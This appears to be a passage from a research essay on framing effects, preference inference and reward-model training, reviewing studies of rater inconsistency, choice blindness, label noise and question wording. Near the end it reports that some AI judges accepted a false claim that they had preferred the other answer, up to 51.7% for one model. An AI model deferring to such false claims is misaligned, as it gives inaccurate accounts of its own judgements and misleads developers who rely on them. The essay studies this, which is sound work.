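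| Nobody moves against the default, and employees follow it when they have too little at stake to make a decision worth the effort | 69% |

The data cast doubt on the 78% figure. Groups with a larger share of frame-consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to enrol, and both shares were higher among better-paid employees. This suggests that default-followers were less likely to want the pension than frame-consistent employees were. The last two estimates adjust for this in different ways, and in both a clear majority still wanted to enrol.

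Goldin and Reck also found some evidence that their estimates reflect real reasons for enrolling. Employees kept the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups that seemed keenest to enrol were also the most likely to stay that long.

Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer, for instance by giving some respondents more time. Suppose that with more time, 66% choose A under the frame favouring A and 52% under the frame favouring B. Then 52% always choose A, 34% always choose B and 14% follow the frame. The extra time has made 6% of people consistent, and of these, a third prefer A and two thirds prefer B. If the people who still follow the frame are like them, only about 57% of all respondents prefer A. A survey company could run this experiment cheaply, though it would need a large sample to measure such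 small differences.

### The inner rational agent

These estimates for the whole population assume that every frame-follower prefers one option to the other. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no good reason to assume this. They criticise preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly.

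One of their examples concerns a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers were inconsistent. Three economists proposed fitting prospect theory to her answers and then removing the parts they regard as bias. If the fitted model multiplied her losses by 2.25, for example, the corrected model would multiply them by 1, and the doctor would follow the corrected model.

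According to Infante and colleagues, this procedure models the patient as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's preferences. Nobody has explained how such an agent would form its preferences, or why they would be consistent. In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money. The difference is hard to justify, but it does not show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. Setting the weight on losses to 1 assumes that the sellers were wrong.

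Infante and colleagues make the objection more general with a thought experiment. Joe tends to choose whichever food, cake or fruit, is at the front of a cafeteria counter. "SuperReasoner" has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not settle which is better for Joe overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by following the same slight inclination towards the food at the front. His choices would then depend on the display, just as Joe's do, and correcting Joe's reasoning would not uncover a stable preference. SuperReasoner could adopt a fixed ranking for consistency, but it would be arbitrary, and it would make little sense to call it Joe's.

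The objection is strongest when a person has to weigh different kinds of value, such as health against pleasure. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Most of Goldin and Reck's result also holds even if the objection is right. If frame-followers have no preference, there is no true figure between 50% and 70% for the whole population, but 62.5% is still the figure for people whose choices don't depend on the frame.

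Infante and colleagues include Bernheim and Rangel in their criticism because the rule lets an analyst discard choices made when the person's reasoning was impaired. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the economist Douglas Bernheim defends the rule on the grounds that it defines a person's welfare directly by her choices and assumes nothing about underlying objectives. This is a good answer for the basic rule, which needs no inner agent. It also fits his and Rangel's definition of a mistake as a misunderstanding of the available options, not a failure to pursue one's true aims. Joe understands that he can have cake or fruit, so if he chooses cake in one display and fruit in the other, the rule does not rank them, which is what Infante and colleagues would also recommend.

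A drawback of this defence is that the rule is least informative about the choices that frames affect. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies to further criticism from Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, who would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim argues that this alternative also has limitations.

In another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) keeps the idea of purification but drops the inner agent. This version relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well they were formed. An economist can then ask what would make Joe's preferences coherent without imagining a flawless reasoner inside him. But they would be coherent whether he always chose cake or always chose fruit, so coherence alone does not reveal which he prefers.

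### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

A mathematical result from artificial intelligence research sets a more general limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. The machine sees only a person's behaviour, which they explain in two parts. A reward function describes how much she values each outcome, and a planner describes how she turns those values into actions, including any mistakes.

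Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They define a planner that produces exactly what a person does in every possible situation, regardless of the reward function, so it fits her behaviour whatever preferences we attribute to her. More data cannot help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

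Suppose that Ann chooses A under the first frame and B under the second. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ann wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| A | Correctly under the first frame, wrongly under the second |
| B | Wrongly under the first frame, correctly under the second |
| A under the first frame, B under the second | Always correctly |
| Neither more than the other | By following the frame |

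Consistent choices have the same problem. If Ann chooses A under both frames, she may prefer A, or she may prefer B and always choose the option she likes less. The second explanation is absurd, but her choices do not rule it out. Goldin and Reck exclude it with their third assumption, which no record of choices could test.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the person could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, be perfectly irrational and want the opposite, or want nothing and just act. A realistic explanation has to describe both her values and her particular biases, so it is likely to be more complicated than any of these.

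Economists had already reached a similar conclusion. Bernheim and Rangel cite Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's argument that choices alone cannot identify preferences as one reason their own rule does not try to. According to Infante and colleagues, Kőszegi and Rabin's solution is to assume that everyone prefers more money to less, which few people would dispute. Under that assumption, a gambler who accepts worse odds on red because black has come up five times in a row reveals a belief that red is due. An economist can compare this belief with how often red comes up, identify the mistake and work out what the gambler would have chosen without it.

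Other evidence can help in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing what people knew about the options, asking whether they overlooked something, and using findings from psychology and neuroscience. The theorem still applies if this evidence is treated as more behaviour, since reporting a mistake is also behaviour. The evidence helps identify preferences only with a further assumption, for example that people who fail a comprehension test did not intend to choose the option they misunderstood. Preferences can therefore still be inferred, but only by assuming something about how people go wrong, and anyone who infers them should state that assumption.

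Premise 4 is correct that conflicting answers do not by themselves reveal a preference. But if the data include more than one frame, an analyst can estimate what frame-consistent choosers prefer, using assumptions that are often reasonable. If the company in the worked example had used only the frame favouring A, it would have learned that at least 30% of people prefer B, but not how many of the other 70% prefer A and how many were following the frame.

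## How question wording enters a reward model

Developers who train AI models on human feedback usually ask raters a single question, such as "Which response is better?", about thousands of pairs of answers. Comparing two answers removes some framing effects and leaves others in place. Whether a reward model trained on the results learns the frame along with the preference, as stated in premise 5, therefore depends on how the frame affects the raters.

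### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. According to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, developers typically base these numbers on the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

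P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 points higher wins 88%.

Training adjusts the rewards until the choices that raters made are as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, A's reward ends up about 1 point above B's. Adding 10 points to every reward would not change any prediction.

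### Which framing effects cancel

As with product rankings, a frame that raises every answer's score equally does not affect comparisons between answers. If a friendly question makes raters like every answer half a point more, subtracting one reward from the other removes the half point, though it would remain in scores given one at a time. Premise 5 is therefore too broad for comparisons, because a reward model trained on them learns only the framing effects that change the difference in reward between two answers.

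A frame that favours one answer in a pair changes the score difference that the reward model learns. For example, raters might favour whichever answer is on the left by the equivalent of 1 point. Randomising the positions only partly solves this. An answer that is really 1 point better wins 88% of the time on the left, where its advantage is 2 points, and 50% of the time on the right, where its advantage is zero. It wins 69% of the time on average, so the reward model still ranks it higher, but by 0.8 points instead of 1.

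The most serious problem arises when a frame changes how much weight raters give each feature. Suppose they care about accuracy and warmth, and the question's wording determines which they care about more. One answer has one unit of accuracy and no warmth, and the other has one unit of warmth and no accuracy.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 × accuracy + warmth | accuracy + 2 × warmth |
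| Accurate answer's reward | 2 | 1 |
| Warm answer's reward | 1 | 2 |
| Accurate answer wins | 73% | 27% |

A developer who uses only the first wording will conclude that raters prefer the accurate answer. More data would only make that conclusion look firmer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 with 100 comparisons, and from 0.96 to 1.04 with 10,000.

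If the developer uses both wordings equally and pools the data, each answer wins half the time. The reward model scores the two equally, although raters were not indifferent under either wording. If 80% of the data came from the first wording, the accurate answer would win 64% of comparisons and its reward would be about 0.6 points higher. The reward would therefore depend on the developer's mix of questions. A developer who records the wording can estimate separate weights for each one and see the conflict, or use Goldin and Reck's method to estimate the preferences of raters who would choose the same answer under both wordings.

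The next stage of training can magnify the effect of question wording. Under the first wording, raters preferred the warm answer 27% of the time, but a language model that could give either answer would score highest by always giving the accurate one.

### Changing the question in a driving game

To test whether a question changes a reward model without changing what raters value, researchers need to know what the raters value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by teaching raters the point values in a game where a vehicle drives across a grid. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The raters then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

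Even when everyone agrees on the points, people can sensibly compare paths by the score so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose a car on one path picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, for a total of −2, and a car on another path drives straight toward the destination, for a total of −3. The first path has the better score, although the second shows better decisions.

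Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move raters towards one standard or the other in three ways. They displayed each path's value on that standard, trained raters to calculate it, or changed the question. In the third experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", a second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

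They then trained reward models on each group's answers, worked out how a vehicle would drive if it maximised the learned rewards, and scored its driving with the game's real points. The last column shows whether near-perfect driving was more common than with rewards learned from the control group's answers.

| What changed | Intended standard | People in the group | Answers moved towards it | Driving |
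|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed value | Points so far | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Displayed value | Quality of decisions | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points so far | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Points so far | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Quality of decisions | 10 | No | Better |
| Question | Points so far | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
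| Question | Quality of decisions | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

The raters in the third row compared paths as they had been taught, yet the learned rewards produced worse driving, which is a reason not to judge raters by how well they follow instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to a limit of such comparisons. If both paths have three moves, adding the same amount to the reward for every move leaves the difference in points unchanged. The comparison therefore can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one, and a vehicle that earned points for moving might score higher by driving in circles than by arriving. Pairs with a path that ended early help to show which is right, but only 72 of the 500 pairs had one.

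Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted raters to consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. The answers did not shift significantly towards that standard, but they did shift significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

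The evidence about wording is weaker than the evidence about training. The researchers removed 33 of 60 people for failing checks of attention or understanding, which left only nine raters for each question. Each group gave up to 450 answers, and the significance tests compared answers rather than people, so a few unusual raters could have produced the difference. The researchers also judged the effect on driving from graphs instead of testing it statistically.

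The questions about "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" also differ in meaning, so a rater can answer them differently without violating description invariance. Most language model training compares single answers, for which the two standards largely agree. The experiments show how a question can alter a reward model while the values stay fixed, but they don't show how often equivalent questions do so in practice.

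### Choosing the better option or rejecting the worse one

Asking raters both "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" is a stricter test of wording effects. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two questions give the same information about a pair, so if 73% of raters call A better, 73% should call B worse.

In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people do not treat choosing and rejecting as opposites. In one of his eight problems, participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent was average in every respect, while the other had strong advantages, including a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of work-related travel. Asked which parent should get custody, 64% of participants picked the second parent. Asked which should be denied custody, 55% picked that same parent. The two percentages add up to 119%, but they would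 total about 100% if people treated the questions as opposites.

Shafir's explanation was that people look for advantages when choosing and for drawbacks when rejecting, so an option with many of both is chosen disproportionately often under one question and rejected disproportionately often under the other. The question changes how much weight people give each attribute, as in the accuracy and warmth example, so a reward model trained on answers to one question could rank the parents differently from one trained on answers to the other.

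In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people online. For the seven problems with two options, the table shows the percentage who chose the mixed option plus the percentage who rejected it.

| Problem | 1993 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% |
| Holiday | 115% | 96% |
| University course | 110% | 95% |
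| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% |
| Political candidate | 113% | 80% |

Only the two lottery problems replicated. The candidate problem and an eighth problem, with three lotteries, showed significant effects in the opposite direction, and the other four showed no clear effect. The custody problem had already failed to replicate in the second Many Labs project, for which FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting* entry lists a small effect in the opposite direction.

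Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were out of date. They asked people to rate each feature from −5 to 5, and people rated several features of the supposedly neutral parent as clearly positive, including "average working hours" at 2.0. They then wrote two new versions of the custody problem, using these ratings to choose the features. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it, a total of 128%. In the second, which kept the mixed parent's 1993 description and changed only the other parent, the total was again 119%. Both experiments were preregistered and had more than 550 participants.

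These results make it likely that the effect is real for some options. However, Shafir and Cheek no longer have the original ratings, so nobody can check how much the features changed. Their reply also updates only one of the eight problems. In *On the process and value of direct close replications* (2025), Chandrashekar and Feldman defend repeating the original materials and ask for full transparency about the theory's assumptions. Developers would similarly benefit from knowing beforehand which answers the effect will distort.

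Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, argues that people may make more errors when rejecting than when choosing. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and everyone asked to choose does so correctly. If errors in the rejecting group mean that only 60% keep A, then 40% reject it, and the percentages choosing and rejecting A add up to 110%, even though nobody has changed the weight on any feature. For the same reason, the total for an unpopular option should be less than 100%. In the replication's candidate problem, it was 80%, with 9% choosing the mixed candidate and 71% rejecting him.

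Errors of this kind would shrink the differences between a reward model's rewards but preserve their ranking, whereas a change in weights could reverse the ranking.

Errors do not explain all the results. They can pull a majority towards 50% but not past it, so if 71% would award custody to the mixed parent, no more than half should deny it. In Shafir and Cheek's first new version, 57% denied it. If the true figure were 50%, a result at least that far from it would occur only about 2% of the time. Errors also cannot easily explain Shafir's original candidate problem, where the mixed candidate was unpopular but the shares choosing and rejecting that candidate still added up to 113%. The wording of a question therefore probably changes how people weigh the features of some options, but none of these studies used AI answers, and the results do not show which answers would be affected.

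### How reward models score "best" and "worst"

Christian and colleagues gave ten publicly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and the vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

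Questions worded with "best" and "greatest" produced very similar rewards. With "best", rewards differed more among positive words than among negative words in nine of the ten models. With "worst", rewards differed more among negative words on average, though only five models showed this individually.

Many tokens scored badly under both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both. The rewards for "worst" were therefore not the reverse of the rewards for "best".

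This is not necessarily inconsistent. A fragment of computer code is a poor answer to either question, and "depends" is a tolerable answer to both. A good reward model should also favour different answers when the user asks for the best thing ever than when the user asks for the worst. The experiment changed the user's question, not the question raters answered during training, so it is weak evidence that the raters' question shaped the rewards.

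Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which response is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, which would be a problem if the developer wants to prevent harmful ones. Testing this would require training two reward models on the same pairs, one with raters choosing the better answer and the other with raters choosing the worse. The human evidence they cite is the holiday choice from Shafir's experiments, one of the problems that did not replicate.

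### Leaving out an answer

The answers a question allows can matter as much as its wording. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, for example, millions of people decided online whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Their choices favoured women over men, the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. But participants had no way to say directly that the car should ignore such features.

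In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave about half of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain the option of treating groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it.

Both results may be accurate, because someone can think that sex should not count and still choose to save a woman if forced to pick. But a reward model trained on the forced choices would learn a large preference for saving women. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 87.7% majority implies a difference of about 2 points, twice the difference between the accurate and warm answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count "no preference" as half a vote for each side. If a developer counted "equally" the same way, the difference would be at most 0.04 points.

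In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the survey, argue that the wording of the new answer also framed the choice. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues note that for half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

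They also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, but not for age, where users still favoured the young. In contrast, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat children and elderly people equally. Status was the only feature on which the slider positions clearly differed from the same users' earlier choices, which had favoured people of high status. On the slider, they most often chose equality.

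Each slider, however, started at a position that the researchers had estimated from the user's own choices, which may have acted as an anchor. The agreement between the choices and the sliders on age is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of users. The result for status is more convincing, because users moved the slider away from its starting position.

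## How stable the ratings used to train AI models are

The experiments on question wording used driving games, custody cases and self-driving cars, so they do not show how unstable people's ratings of AI models are. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure that instability in two public datasets by looking for people who had rated nearly the same item twice. They conclude that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. Their evidence is weaker than it appears from their headline figures, largely because many of the items they compared were not the same.

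### Two public datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from many countries talked to AI models, often about values or controversial subjects. As *PRISM-X* (2026) describes, each person wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models by marking a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted each mark to a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and the person rated two more of its answers at each turn.

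For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people based in the United States scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI model, not of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The measure equals 1 for identical prompts. They counted two prompts as similar if they reached at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a similar pair inconsistent if one person's ratings of the two prompts differed by 15 points or more.

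| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

### Different answers to the same message

In most of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, people gave different scores to different answers, as raters should, so these pairs are not evidence of instability. The prompts were identical in 135 of the pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65.

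The median of 56% probably has the same flaw. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat the analysis with the same cut-off of 0.9 but find 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The number is probably larger because four answers to one opening message make six pairs with the same prompt.

A fairer test uses the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. Scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

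These labels are the researchers' own interpretation. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent cases, so they cannot say how often people give identical answers similar scores.

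Some of the 44 cases may not be changes over time. PRISM showed two answers from the same model at each turn, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", a message she is unlikely to have sent in two conversations. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the person left the marker in the middle of the line. Such scores would still be poor training data, but they would not show that anyone's opinion had changed.

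### Three reworded requests

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the two prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt is about how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other is about how to gain the trust of teenagers online. These four pairs account for about two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies.

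Ghafouri and colleagues consider the other three pairs equivalent, so these are the real test of description invariance:

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

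Across the three pairs, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One person rated the reactor request 100 under one wording and 0 under the other.

Random error could produce many of these differences. Nobody scored the same wording twice, so the size of that error is unknown. If the error in each score had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even if the wording had no effect.

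Premise 5 concerns b, the systematic shift in the equation r = v + b + e. This shift shows up in the averages. In two of the three pairs, the average moved by about a point or less, so the individual differences cancelled out. Only the reactor request's average shifted clearly, by 15 points.

Even those two wordings may not be equivalent. One is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which sounds like sabotage. The other is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, which might come from a reckless operator who wants more electricity. The Goldman Sachs prompts are not equivalent either, since one is about senior executives and the other is about the chief executive. A single researcher made these judgements.

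Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two pairs of reworded harm requests. Two people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, yet the rewording moved the average score by 17.7 points across the two pairs. Even if those two people had moved from one end of the scale to the other, they would account for only about 13 points of that, so the others must have moved by at least 5 points on average. The survey also asked some people how much they liked an AI's answer and others how much they preferred it. This would have directly tested how question wording affects ratings, but the paper gives results only for the harm requests.

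### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the least consistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and raises average harm scores by 13 points. If so, inconsistency would bias the data towards leniency, not just add random noise.

For these results, the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio below 1 means the person scored prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general, and most raters' average ratios were below 1. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation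 between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

But the prompts within a theme are different requests, so a careful rater may have good reason to score them differently. A rater who distinguishes looking up a business address from stealing medical records will have a higher ratio than one who condemns every request about personal data.

The limits of the scale may also explain part of the correlation. Suppose a strict rater scores every harmful request between 90 and 100, and every harmless one close to 0. Her scores have little room to vary within a harmful theme, but they vary widely overall, so her ratio is low. A more lenient rater who spreads the same harmful requests between 30 and 90 will have a higher ratio, so the strict rater will look more consistent because of her strictness.

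The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would raise the overall average by only about 7 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, which filters out the less consistent raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, and the reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare these results with dropping a random half of the raters, which would also change some verdicts on prompts that score near 50.

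### Replies about noise and inattention

One objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but reply that different problems need different remedies. They say a developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but should question someone more carefully if her opinion depends on the wording. They accept that if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. Their reply is good, but their further argument, that the errors lean towards leniency, depends on the doubtful ratio.

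Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on the content and persist among people who pass attention checks. But people who pass can still be bored, and someone who reads a request about a reactor carefully may not care how she scores a greeting.

The researchers also found no type of person to screen out. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. They estimated that about half of the variation came from differences between themes and only about 11% from differences between raters. Some themes may have high ratios simply because their prompts are more varied, but the small share from raters suggests that removing a few careless people would not help much.

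### Checks on rating data

Despite these weaknesses, the proposed checks would supply the evidence that the two datasets lack. The simplest check is to show raters some items again, with at least 20 other items in between. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

They also suggest rewording 10% to 15% of the items without changing their meaning. If different raters see different versions at random, a difference between the average ratings shows the systematic shift b. Giving both versions to the same raters, preferably days apart, shows which of them change their answers. For important datasets, they also recommend randomising the order of items.

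Repeated comparisons are better for measuring how stable a dataset's ratings are than for judging individual raters. A rater with an 80% chance of repeating each choice will usually repeat 12 to 19 of 20, so a strict cut-off could exclude her by bad luck.

These checks cannot detect a stable misunderstanding. If one person always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "comforting", both will pass while rating different things. Interviewing raters, or asking them separately about accuracy and tone, could reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option for people without an opinion.

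### Raters who miss a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters in a different way, based on an earlier experiment. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then asked people to explain their choices, but sometimes secretly showed them the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swaps and were not just afraid to mention them.

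Wu applied the method to AI ratings. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had released for training. After some choices, a new page displayed one answer, told the person that she had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer she had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. AI models did most of the work of sorting the explanations:

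| What the explanation showed | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The person said she had not chosen this answer | 9% |
| Her reasons fitted the answer she had chosen | 34.5% |
| Her reasons fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Her reasons were too vague to tell | 35.5% |

One person chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate. But the reasons people gave fitted their original choice more often than they clearly fitted the swapped answer. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

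### Whether a missed swap means an unstable choice

Wu treats the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences, but the swap came after the choice. Ordinary rating software records each choice immediately and nobody swaps it, so the 91% is not an error rate for training labels.

A person can choose between two unfamiliar texts for good reasons and still not notice when the chosen text is swapped for the other, perhaps because they forgot the details and trusted the page to show the right one. The title *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates that poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Detection also varies between tasks. People detected 40.5% of the changes to their earlier ratings in that experiment, while participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of the altered answers in a questionnaire.

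People can also reject the option they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants chose faces by moving a cursor, and they confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement. Whether someone notices a mismatch therefore depends on more than her preference. A swap can also change the preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people sometimes like an option more after being led to believe they chose it.

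To test stability directly, researchers would ask the same people to compare the same answers again, without a swap. Wu leaves this for future research. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would produce 50%, which is a less direct sign of trouble. The dataset's creators had agreed with its raters 63% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and both sides made mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the disagreement could instead come from stable differences in taste.

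### Training on swapped labels

Wu also asked how much label error a reward model can tolerate. The experiment used about 160,000 pairs of answers and two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Before training, Wu swapped the labels of a random share of pairs, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one.

The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. It fell to chance with 50% swapped, which makes the labels random. The average difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

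Wu describes this as damage that the standard accuracy test hardly detects, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts much of the pattern. If one answer's reward is 2 points higher, raters choose it 88% of the time. Swapping 30% of labels at random lowers that share to 65% and the learned difference to about 0.6 points. The better answer still gets the higher learned reward, as it would at any rate of random swapping below 50%.

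A smaller difference in reward can still matter when a model learns from limited data. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The more training labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection improved the answers, and with 50% swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet the reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, which were also far from perfect.

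The damage was much worse when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward than on the 30% with the largest. Raters are probably least stable on pairs with small differences, but an undecided rater would answer roughly at random, whereas Wu reversed every label. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the damage unstable raters do.

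### AI judges as replacements for raters

Some developers avoid human inconsistency by having an AI model pick the better answer. Wu tested fifteen of these AI judges on 200 pairs of answers. After each judge had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

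Unlike human participants, the judges could reread their earlier explanations. When Wu had them first give only the letter of their choice, without an explanation, four judges accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still detected nearly every false statement.

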